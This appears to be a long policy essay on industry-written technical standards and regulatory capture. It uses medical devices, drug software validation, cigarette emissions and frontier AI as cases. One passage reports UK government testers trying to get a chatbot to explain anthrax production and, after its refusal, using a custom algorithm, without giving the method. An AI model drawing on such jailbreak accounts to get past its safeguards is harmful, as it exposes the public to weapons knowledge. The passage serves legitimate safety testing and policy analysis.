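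Suppose every maker of infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a vein at a set rate, follows an association's guide that recommends testing the dose software only with ordinary values. A nurse misplaces a decimal point, the pump accepts the figure, and the patient receives ten times the intended dose. When the patient sues, the manufacturer can show the jury the guide and prove that all its competitors tested their pumps the same way. The jury may find this persuasive, because an industry-wide practice may reflect knowledge of risks and costs. But the patient can reply that testing extreme values was cheap and that programmers elsewhere did it routinely.

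Hand later put the comparison into a formula, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A party is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose the extra tests cost $50,000 and reduce the chance of one serious overdose by two percentage points, and the overdose would cause $5 million of harm. The expected saving is $100,000, so leaving out the tests was careless even if nobody in the industry ran them. If the tests reduced the chance by only half a point, the saving would be $25,000 and the manufacturer's conduct would look reasonable. Juries seldom have such figures, and many never see the formula, but they weigh the same factors.

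The patient must also prove that the extra tests would have exposed the fault. If they would not have, the manufacturer is not liable for omitting them, however weak the guide was.

Following a guide helps a firm in court but does not guarantee that it will escape liability, and ignoring a good guide gives the other side evidence. This pushes firms to follow the guide and sometimes to go beyond it. There are exceptions, as many American states judge doctors largely by their profession's customs, and legislatures can make compliance with a standard a defence. Ohio did this in 2018 for companies that follow recognised cybersecurity frameworks and then suffer a data breach. Without such a law, a court can find a whole industry careless, but only after someone has been hurt and can trace the injury to a missing precaution.

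### Contracts, insurers and auditors

A contract can make a standard compulsory even where the state has chosen to leave it optional. FDA decided not to apply ISO 13485 to companies that make only components for medical devices, but its rule does not stop device makers from requiring their suppliers to follow the standard. A supplier that signs such a contract and then uses a different method breaches it, even if its parts are just as safe, unless the contract allows equivalent methods. Before signing, the supplier can negotiate the wording or give up the customer.

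Contract terms can also give outsiders a say. After a fire in 2012 and a building collapse in 2013 at garment factories in Bangladesh, Western retailers wrote safety standards into their supply contracts. Clark and Hadfield compare two of these schemes. American retailers such as Gap set up an alliance that wrote standards for its members' contracts and inspected factories. European retailers such as H&M went further, with an accord that outside arbitrators could enforce. An official of the International Labour Organization chaired the accord's board, which included union representatives.

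An insurer can refuse to cover a firm that does not follow a code, charge it more, or make compliance a condition of the policy. If compliance is a condition, the insurer may refuse to pay for a fire at a business that departed from the code. The business can dispute the policy's meaning in court, but showing that its precautions were reasonable may not help. American fire insurers helped found the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. The association now publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities have adopted as law.

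Auditors apply standards chosen by others, but their interpretation can matter as much as the wording. FDA and regulators from four other countries take part in a programme in which private auditors check medical device makers against ISO 13485 and each country's extra requirements. FDA accepts some of these audits in place of its own routine inspections. Much of the standard requires measures "as appropriate", so the auditor must decide what is appropriate in each factory. A manufacturer can contest a finding with the auditing company. It also pays that company, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient.

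### Paying to read the law

Standards bodies hold copyright in their standards, and many get part of their income from selling them. This causes little trouble while a standard is optional, but once it has legal effect, people may have to pay to find out what the law requires.

Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal materials, has fought for public access to standards in both the United States and Europe. With an Irish group, Right to Know, it asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal in March 2024. It reasoned that because harmonised standards are part of EU law, as it had held in *James Elliott*, the public has an overriding interest in reading them.

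Euronews (2024) reported that CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, considered their copyright untouched by the ruling, while the applicants' lawyers predicted "a full reset" because nobody could sell what the Commission had to give away. The visible changes have been more modest. National standards bodies set up platforms for access, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’* (2026). ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, sued the Commission, arguing among other things that it failed to consult them and did not assess whether the public interest extended to international standards as well as harmonised ones (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025).

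A Dutch case about cigarettes has since shown that access may achieve little. EU law limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide a cigarette may emit, and relies on ISO standards to measure them. Cigarette filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke during the test, but smokers cover the holes with their fingers and lips. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), an article by the anti-smoking foundation that brought the case, puts real emissions at two to three times the measured figure on average. The legal limit for tar is 10 milligrams, but the amount this allows in practice depends on the ISO method.

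The foundation asked the Dutch authorities in 2018 to enforce the limits, and they refused. In 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed that the ISO method was valid and enforceable against manufacturers, as Agence Europe reported. Manufacturers could obtain the standards from national bodies, but the method did not bind the general public because they could not look the standards up in the *Official Journal*. According to Debrecen Sun's *Filter cigarettes*, the Court also found that the international tobacco treaty does not prohibit all industry participation in making rules.

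The case returned to the Court, which ruled in April 2026 that access to the standards must be free of charge. It added that the EU must bear the cost, according to the press release *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). The ruling in *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) gave the foundation a right to read the industry's measuring method, but because the foundation had read the standards, it could not insist on a different method. Only a change in EU law is likely to replace the industry's method. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment because it left copyright unchanged. A month earlier, a Commission official had told a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee that standards should be "public, free, and accessible" and that the coming reform should put the Court's rulings into effect (EESC, 2026).

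American courts have reached a similar result through copyright law. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* that a non-profit could post standards that governments had incorporated into law. It ruled that this was fair use, an exception to copyright, and did not decide whether the standards had lost their copyright. In 2026 another appeals court provisionally extended the reasoning to a business, UpCodes, which sells research tools for building codes and lets anyone with an account read the codes for free. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the court declined to stop UpCodes from posting ten standards written by ASTM, a standards body. A model building code had incorporated those standards, and cities such as Philadelphia had adopted that code as law.

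Standards bodies reply that free copies will deprive them of the money they need to write good standards. The court in the UpCodes case took this risk seriously but had no figures on how much of ASTM's income came from standards that were also law. The loss is smaller when the law adopts a fixed edition, because the standards body can sell later ones. ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards in the case. FDA compromises by directing people to a free, read-only copy of ISO 13485, which is enough for a manufacturer checking a clause but less convenient for anyone who wants to copy or search the text. Having the government pay with public money, as the European ruling requires, seems fairer than charging readers or leaving the standards body with the loss. It also avoids making the body more dependent on money from industry.

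The judges tied free access to a document's legal effect, so an association can still charge for a guide that inspectors merely expect firms to know, such as GAMP, which ISPE sells.

### When competitors write the rules

A firm that helps write or interpret a standard can use it against a rival. In the 1970s Hydrolevel, a small company, began winning customers for a new safety device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, the leading seller of such devices, was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code, which most states had adopted. He and the committee's chairman helped draft an inquiry to the Society about devices with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then prepared the reply, which went out on the Society's letterhead and suggested that such devices were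 unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed the reply to customers.

The Supreme Court held the Society liable under antitrust law in 1982. The Society argued that it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The Court answered that the volunteers had acted with the Society's apparent authority, and that a body with such influence had to guard against misuse of its name.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on the National Electrical Code, which allowed builders to run wires through steel pipes. A manufacturer of plastic pipes asked the National Fire Protection Association to allow plastic too, and an expert panel agreed. Before the members voted, steel companies recruited about 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules, and they argued that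 the law protected them because their aim was to influence the governments that would adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that companies may lobby a legislature for a rule that hurts their rivals but do not get the same immunity when they pack a private body whose members have a commercial stake in the result.

Standards bodies can reply that they have learned from these cases. Balanced committees and rights of appeal make both schemes harder to repeat, and Circular A-119 calls for such safeguards. Volunteers might also stop serving if every disputed standard could lead to ruinous damages. In 2004 Congress changed the law so that standards organisations that notify the government of their work generally pay only actual damages instead of the usual triple amount. It did not change the liability of participating companies.

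Antitrust law is a poor remedy for a standard that is too weak. Hydrolevel and the plastic pipe maker could sue because they lost sales. If all the manufacturers on a committee prefer a cheap test to a thorough one, they may all benefit, and the people at risk from their products will usually have no antitrust claim.

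## The argument from expertise

Regulators accept the risk that competitors will slant the rules mainly because the industry knows more than they do. The case for letting industry write the document runs as follows:

1. Firms know things about their technology that the regulator does not.
2. They will put that knowledge into a document that others can use.
3. They can update the document faster than a government can change the law.
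4. Firms comply more readily with rules they helped to write.
5. Relying on the document therefore protects the public better than rules the regulator would write alone.

Two early papers on AI regulation accept parts of this case but stop well short of its conclusion. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers pilot safety practices with academics and civil society, and that these practices could become standards and eventually law. But they expected self-regulation alone to be insufficient. Eight of the paper's 24 contributors listed affiliations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab, so these doubts are hard to dismiss as hostility to the industry. A year later, Schuett and colleagues recommended that the law start with broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, and let developers work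 out how to meet them. They wanted close supervision of this process because they assumed that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest.

### What firms know and what they disclose

The first premise is largely true of AI. Schuett and colleagues note that developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay them far more than other research institutions can, and give them unrestricted access to the models. Companies have also invented many of the field's safety methods. They credit OpenAI with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

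Security is a partial exception. Government specialists have long experience of defending secrets against foreign states. Schuett and colleagues think many companies lack that experience, and recommend drawing on it when writing security requirements for AI.

An AI developer may know much more than its regulator and still understand its own product poorly. Anderljung and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and that the methods for finding them are immature. A drug company, by contrast, can measure how much of the active ingredient a tablet contains, so an inspector who defers to the company is at least relying on someone who can check the answer.

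The second premise is weaker, because firms that hold knowledge do not always disclose it. GAMP's founders could pool what they knew because they all faced the same American inspectors and gained from a common answer. By contrast, a developer that publishes its discovery of a dangerous ability in its own model could alarm customers, help rivals and give plaintiffs evidence. Publishing could also help attackers, which is a legitimate reason for secrecy, and Anderljung and colleagues want regulators to guard such information closely. But someone who reads only the published document cannot tell which of these reasons explains a gap in it.

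The same paper suggests that regulators consider mandatory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection. Regulators would have little need for these if firms volunteered what they knew.

An association's guide contains only what its members are willing to share with one another. Frontier safety frameworks contain even less shared knowledge, because each company writes its own and decides what its competitors may read.

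### How quickly the documents change

The history of drug and device regulation gives some support to the third premise, though less than its defenders might expect.

| Document | Who writes it | Main versions | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMP, since its fourth edition | Industry association | 2001, 2008, 2022 | 14 years |
| Annex 11 | European regulators | 1992, 2011; revision still in draft | 19 years |
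| US quality rules for device makers | FDA | 1996, 2024 | 28 years |
| Part 11 | FDA | 1997; no general revision since | 29 years so far |

The association was faster than the regulators, but it left GAMP 5 in place for 14 years while much of the software industry moved to cloud computing. Formal standards committees can be slow too. European standards take six years on average to develop, and ISO 13485's 2016 edition was almost ten years old when it became binding on American device makers.

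Comparing a guide with a law also overstates the guide's advantage, because regulators can write guidance too. FDA replaced its software guidance for device makers within five months to fit its new rules. The revision was modest, but it shows that an agency can change its advice quickly when it does not have to amend a regulation.

Industry's speed helps most when a subject is new. ISPE's guide to AI came out while European regulators were still drafting their annex on the subject. But with ordinary computers, FDA's first rules and the original Annex 11 both came before GAMP.

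Anderljung and colleagues fear that premature regulation would lock in immature practices. This is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but an agency could put it in guidance and update it there. A company can also weaken its own framework as quickly as it can strengthen it, whereas an association has to persuade volunteers from many firms to make either change.

### Whether firms comply more readily

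Firms plausibly comply more readily with rules they helped to write. Engineers who chose a procedure understand its purpose and cannot easily call it unreasonable. But firms also comply readily with rules that require little of them.

Suppose 95% of firms would follow an industry-written rule that prevents 10% of the accidents at each firm that follows it, but only 70% would follow a stricter official rule that prevents 40%. If the firms are otherwise alike, the industry's rule prevents 9.5% of all accidents and the official rule prevents 28%. The industry's rule would do better only if fewer than about 24% of firms followed the official one. A high compliance rate is therefore weak evidence that a rule protects anyone.

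Most firms that follow a guide did not help write it. The suppliers who used the first GAMP guide could only comment on drafts. They had reason to follow it because their customers had to satisfy inspectors, and that reason would have been just as strong if FDA had written the guide.

Frontier AI has so few developers that all of them could take part, and the US government is moving in that direction. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence may allow industry leaders to set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. The task force carrying out the pact has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names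 four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, so the pact may never show whether they comply more readily with terms they accepted voluntarily.

### Whether the regulator can judge the result

Regulators seldom write rules alone, although the argument compares industry's document with rules written that way. The drafters of the new Annex 11 had thousands of comments to draw on, many presumably from firms. A government can also hire experts. Schuett and colleagues cite American nuclear regulation, which began with concrete rules from the regulator's own specialists and later became more flexible.

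They still favour starting with principles for AI, partly because they think regulators can assess a company's practices much more easily than they can specify them. Under their proposal, a developer might submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. The regulator would look for flaws in it, with help from independent specialists if necessary. They suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. They also call for governments to build expertise urgently, so that regulators can eventually make these assessments without outside help.

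Progress on that has been uneven. The American body that tests new models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, so CAISSI's annual budget would not have paid for one at the time.

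In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously backed a bill to put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this amount "insufficient". He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

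Britain has gone much further. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm.

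In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even if the institute spread this over four years, the increase alone would be about four times CAISSI's budget each year.

OpenAI and Anthropic are far larger than CAISI, with thousands of employees each, although most of them do not work on safety. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the two companies will give up to £200 million in credits for using their models to a new British public laboratory that looks for biological threats. At the same exchange rate, £200 million is about $268 million, or nearly 27 times CAISI's annual budget. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value, but the offer is still far larger than what the United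 States spends on testing their products.

Money matters because low-budget tests may understate what a model can do. The British institute warned of this in July and said that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Suppose a company commits in its framework to stronger safeguards once a model can break into a well-defended network, and reports that its new model cannot. A public body repeats the test with a small computing budget, and the model fails again. The model might have succeeded with ten times as many attempts, so the second result is weaker confirmation than it seems. If regulators can afford only small tests, judging a company's claims may be no easier for them than writing the rules.

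### How regulators lose skill

Reliance on industry could weaken a regulator over time. An agency that no longer writes technical rules has less need for people who can write them. When those people leave, fewer of the remaining staff can find the faults in an industry document, and the agency has to rely more heavily on the next one. Higher pay in industry speeds this up.

Drug regulators show only mild signs of losing their own expertise. The outdated GAMP table in the PIC/S manual suggests that nobody has regularly reviewed the borrowed text. But after two decades of pointing firms to GAMP, FDA wrote its own new approach to software testing, which departed from the industry's habits in ways that some validation specialists disliked. An agency can evidently cite an outside guide for years and still keep people who can think independently of it.

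CAISSI has lost capacity mainly for other reasons. Its director left within days of taking the job in April 2026, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the centre.

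Critics worry that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, but others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more money, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Politics and a small budget explain the centre's troubles better than reliance on company documents does. Yet a government that has asked companies to police themselves has less reason to fix its own testing body. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

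A public body can hire the expertise it lacks, as Britain has done, though much of that expertise comes from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, contributed to the 2023 paper while she worked at OpenAI. Staff like her know how developers work and where to look for problems, but they may also share the industry's assumptions or hope to return to it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating staff between roles and making former regulators wait before they can work for the companies they regulated. Both measures protect independence but sacrifice some expertise, because rotation moves people away from subjects they have mastered and waiting periods make public jobs less attractive.

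### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

"Expertise" covers knowledge of how a technology works, which controls are feasible, and how much risk is acceptable. Firms have a strong claim to know how their technology works and a decent claim to know which controls are feasible, but they have no special claim to decide how much risk other people should bear.

If a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer is well placed to measure how much help it gives. The developer also knows whether a filter would block the dangerous answers and how many harmless questions it would block by mistake. The developer has a motive to exaggerate that number, but outsiders can compare its claims with what other companies achieve.

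Suppose that, with the filter in place, releasing the model would add a 1 in 2,000 chance of an attack each year. An engineer's training can't settle whether the model's benefits justify that risk. Many of the potential victims will never have used the model, while the developer earns money from releasing it.

This conflict can lead to a bad decision even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a further safeguard would cost the developer $20 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm. The developer would bear $10 million of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers. The safeguard is worthwhile for society, but the developer saves a net $10 million by leaving it out.

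Defenders of industry authorship can answer that these kinds of knowledge are hard to separate. Deciding how many tests to run also decides how much risk will remain. Allowing lighter checks on widely used software, as GAMP does, is one such choice, and the ISO method for measuring tar affects how much smokers may legally inhale. But this overlap strengthens the case for public oversight of technical details, because choices about acceptable risk are easy to miss in them.

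Companies can also reasonably complain that officials are blamed for accidents but rarely for delaying useful products. Developers know a lot about what the public would lose through delay, and regulators should hear that evidence before setting limits. But patients and workers can also give evidence about benefits and harms, and nobody concludes from this that they should write the rule.

Legislatures often avoid naming a limit, which creates a harder problem. If the law requires only an "acceptable" level of risk, as Schuett and colleagues suggest it might at first, the developer proposes a level in its safety case and the regulator has to accept or reject it. They treat the regulator's decision mainly as a matter of expertise. Technical staff can establish whether the evidence supports the developer's estimate of 1 in 2,000, but someone accountable to the public has to tell them whether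 that risk is low enough.

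## What regulatory capture is and how to test for it

A regulator that depends on an industry for knowledge may come to serve that industry, which people usually call regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that critics equate capture with corruption, influence and regulatory failure of every kind. By their definition, an industry captures regulation when it deliberately acts to turn that regulation, "consistently or repeatedly", away from the public interest and toward its own. The definition covers how officials apply a rule as well as its text, so an agency can be captured without changing its regulations.

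Suppose an agency drops a test for medical software after manufacturers complain about it. If the manufacturers proved that the test missed the faults it was meant to find, they influenced the agency without harming patients. If the agency's engineers had already decided to drop the test, the two sides agreed. If everyone sincerely thought the test was useless but it later turned out to catch a dangerous fault, the agency made an honest mistake. The decision points to capture only if the manufacturers knowingly pushed for a change that would leave the public worse off and their pressure helped bring it about. Even then, one decision is not enough to meet the definition, which requires a pattern.

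Other scholars define capture much more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines it as the process through which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, ISPE would capture the British regulator whenever it persuaded officials to reword a sentence. The broad definition suits research on how much influence companies have, but it does not distinguish a regulator that learned something from industry from one that gave in to it.

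### Why concentrated interests win

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Suppose a rule adds $3 a year to what each of 20 million customers pays for a product, and five firms share the extra $60 million. Each firm gains $12 million, so it is worth spending $1 million on lobbying. Each customer would save only $3 a year by defeating the rule, which isn't worth an afternoon of their time. Customers would also have to find one another and raise money from people who would benefit whether or not they contributed. Engstrom (2013) calls this kind of capture a structural problem because it arises from unequal stakes and the difficulty some groups have in organising.

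Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Governments can pay subsidies, keep out competitors and keep prices high, and politicians need the votes and money that an organised industry can supply. One of his examples was American states' weight limits on trucks, which competed with railways. He found that states tended to allow heavier trucks if their farmers owned many trucks, or if their railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

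Those patterns fit Stigler's theory, but they do not show why legislators voted as they did. He thought scholars should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss object that almost every regulation makes somebody richer, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They also criticise the remedy that Stigler and many of his followers drew from the theory, which was to weaken or abolish regulation.

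Carpenter and Moss instead ask how much damage the industry has done. Suppose a safety rule would bring the public $100 million a year in net benefits, and industry pressure reduces this to $60 million. They call this weak capture, because the public still gains from having the rule. If pressure turned the benefit into a net loss, the capture would be strong, and the public would do better to repeal or replace the rule.

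Stigler worried mostly about rules that protect established firms from new competitors, and critics raise the same worry about AI safety rules. Carpenter and Moss think recent complaints more often concern what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Deregulation is a poor remedy for corrosive capture because it may be what the firms wanted.

### What counts as proof

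To establish capture, Carpenter and Moss require three things:

1. An account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

They compare a typical accusation of capture to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The argument is a reason to suspect the son, but not enough to convict him. Similarly, it is reasonable to suspect a regulator who votes in a company's favour and then takes a job there, but the vote might still have been right.

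One of the most quoted pieces of evidence in the field fails this test because it is only a prediction by one lawyer with a stake in the outcome. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated railways. He expected the commission to adopt the railways' point of view as it grew older, and to shield them from harsher laws. Scholars and a US senator have since cited his letter as a sign that the commission was captured.

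Carpenter and Moss think the former Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market, is probably the closest to a proven case of capture. Critics argued before Congress in 1975 that the board used its discretion to favour the airlines. But Carpenter and Moss find that even in this case, the airlines' intent and action are hard to prove.

A standard this demanding will miss some real capture, as they acknowledge. Companies rarely write down that they want a rule weakened against the public interest, and many probably persuade themselves that what is good for them is good for the public. The standard is therefore better suited to historical research than to legislation, because lawmakers shouldn't have to prove that capture has occurred before they guard against it.

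### Influence without bribery

Companies can also shape regulation by supplying more information than anyone else can process. American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and the law does not limit how long or technical those comments may be. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how well-funded companies can send letters, data, memoranda and petitions throughout the life of a rule, all of which agency staff have to work through. Groups that represent the wider public can run out of time, money or expertise and drop out, so a company can prevail without winning the argument. The agency is then left hearing mainly from companies about a record that few others understand.

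Wagner calls this information capture and thinks it can happen even when officials are determined to resist and no company is trying to manipulate them. It therefore falls partly outside Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent. Too much information may harm the public just as much when the excess is accidental as when it is deliberate, so a government has reason to prevent both. But volume alone is weak evidence of capture. The 2,900 or so comments on Europe's draft Annex 11 may have overwhelmed the drafters with detail, or the draft may have needed that much correction.

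Officials may also favour an industry because they respect the people in it. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators more readily accept a position from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. He draws on experiments from outside government. In one, players in a bargaining game offered more money to players labelled "stars". The organisers had supposedly based the labels on trivia quiz scores but in fact assigned them almost at random. In another, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons, although the army had assigned the platoons at random.

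American bank regulation gave these tendencies many opportunities to develop. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak also describes a bank executive who greeted a visitor he thought was from the new consumer protection agency. The visitor, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Critics asked how anyone could show that a shared outlook had changed a regulator's decision, and Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded the point because regulatory decisions have too many possible causes. In 2003, for example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised national banks, proposed to exempt them from more state laws. It received over 2,700 letters, and most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but it kept the core of the proposal. Such policies helped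 make the financial system fragile before the crisis of 2007. Yet supporters of deregulation could plausibly argue at the time that it would make credit cheaper, so these policies may have been reasonable bets even though they ended badly.

Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to cultural influence as to any other kind. Officials who come to think like bankers count as captured only if banks deliberately encouraged that outlook for private gain and the public was harmed as a result.

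### How employers' procedures became evidence of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how private practice can change what a law means in court. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out what an employer had to do to comply. Edelman and two colleagues set out a theory of what happened next in a 1999 article, *The endogeneity of legal regulation*. "Endogeneity" here means that the law's content comes partly from the organisations it governs. The process, as she and others later developed it, runs as follows:

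1. The law is ambiguous, so employers look for visible ways to show that they respect it. They set up equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies.
2. These structures spread from one employer to another until people regard them as normal signs of a well-run organisation.
3. Lawyers tell employers that the structures will protect them from lawsuits, and then defend employers in court by pointing to them. Employees and their lawyers may also come to think that an employer with such procedures is complying with the law.
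4. Judges begin to mention the structures, then treat them as relevant, and eventually infer from their existence that the employer did not discriminate.

Suppose a woman sues after being denied a promotion, and her employer shows that a panel scored every candidate on a standard form. A careful judge would ask who sat on the panel, whether it had ever overruled a biased manager, and whether it used the scores, while a deferential judge would reason that a company with a formal process probably treated her fairly. Before the deferential judge, the panel helps the employer win even though no statute required it.

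Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory in *When organizations rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether each judge mentioned the employer's structures, considered them relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, and deferred to them, meaning that the judge inferred fair treatment without examining whether the structures were adequate or effective. Deference became more common over the period. Judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little power and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motive.

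Judges deferred even more often in cases about motive than in cases about a hostile working environment. This is surprising, because in 1998 the Supreme Court had made grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies legally relevant to hostile-environment cases. Judges seem to have relied on procedures most when they had the least other evidence.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to study who won. Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred to their structures. The effect was especially marked in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to be more favourable to employees, so sympathy for business seems an unlikely explanation. Krieger, Best and Edelman suggest that judges, like other people under pressure, use mental shortcuts, and that they associate formal procedures with fairness.

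Many of the procedures did not work, which weakens the inference. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research that found diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little to benefit women and minorities. Agreements did increase the number of women and minority managers when they set specific goals and timetables and an outside body held the employer to them.

Deference may not have caused all those victories, because a judge who already believes an employer may cite its procedures as a convenient reason. The court data also leave out the many disputes that settle without a written opinion, and the sample ends in 1999. Still, the theory predicted both the growth of deference over time and the kinds of cases where judges would defer most, so it was not just fitted to the results.

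Little of this would count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. Employers had no common plan to change the law, and many personnel managers presumably believed in the procedures they created. Edelman's account shows how private practice can acquire legal weight without anyone deciding that it should. The validation specialists who told drug laboratories that they "must" use scripted tests took part in a similar process by treating a habit of the trade as an obligation.

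Regulators also played a more active part in GAMP's history than judges did in Edelman's account. *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) argues that firms and regulators construct the meaning of open-ended rules together. That fits GAMP better than Edelman's account does, since regulators and industry shaped each other's texts. Inspectors can also check a drug company's raw data, whereas judges cannot inspect a manager's motives. But inspectors take the same shortcut as the judges if they accept a thick validation file without asking whether the tests could have found a fault.

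### How AI companies influence policy

*Law Proofing the Future* describes AI as especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These conditions give reason to expect capture, but they don't show that it has happened.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, looked for evidence by interviewing 17 experts on AI policy. They asked which policy outcomes would amount to capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The channels they most often identified were these:

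| Channel | Experts who identified it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and other direct persuasion |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research, for example through funding |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what policymakers learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious people and firms |
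| Media capture | 7 | Shaping press coverage |

The high count for agenda-setting is plausible, because a company that persuades officials to debate which tests it should run on its models may never have to fight a proposal to license them. But the counts measure how many experts raised a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it changed a law. Seventeen experts cannot represent the whole field, and those who study industry influence may be quicker to see it. The interviews also predate the main American laws on frontier AI. The interviews suggest where researchers could look for capture, but do not establish that any policy moved away from the public interest.

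Later work focuses on particular channels of influence. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety practices such as model evaluations to draw regulators toward voluntary standards that industry controls. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how public comments bring evidence to regulators. Comments help test claims of capture because they record what each company asked for, which researchers can compare with the final rule. But they leave out private meetings and seldom reveal whether a company believed its own argument.

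### Whether FDA's 2003 decision was capture

FDA's retreat from Part 11 is a good case for the test because the agency documented much of what happened. It suspended enforcement of requirements such as validation and audit trails, interpreted the rule as covering fewer records, and exempted systems older than the rule if they met certain conditions.

Any verdict on capture depends on how we define the public interest. One reasonable definition is that patients need records that reveal faulty or falsified drug tests, and that a requirement is worth enforcing if this protection justifies its cost. Evidence that the cost of replacing old laboratory systems caused shortages of useful medicines, for example, could count against this definition.

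Policy clearly shifted toward what industry wanted. Industry also acted, through a coalition that met with FDA many times. FDA wrote in its guidance that it had decided to review its Part 11 documents "as a result of these concerns". The agency's new risk-based programme for drug manufacturing also contributed to the decision, but industry's complaints plausibly played an appreciable part. The remaining disputes are about whether the change harmed the public and what the companies intended.

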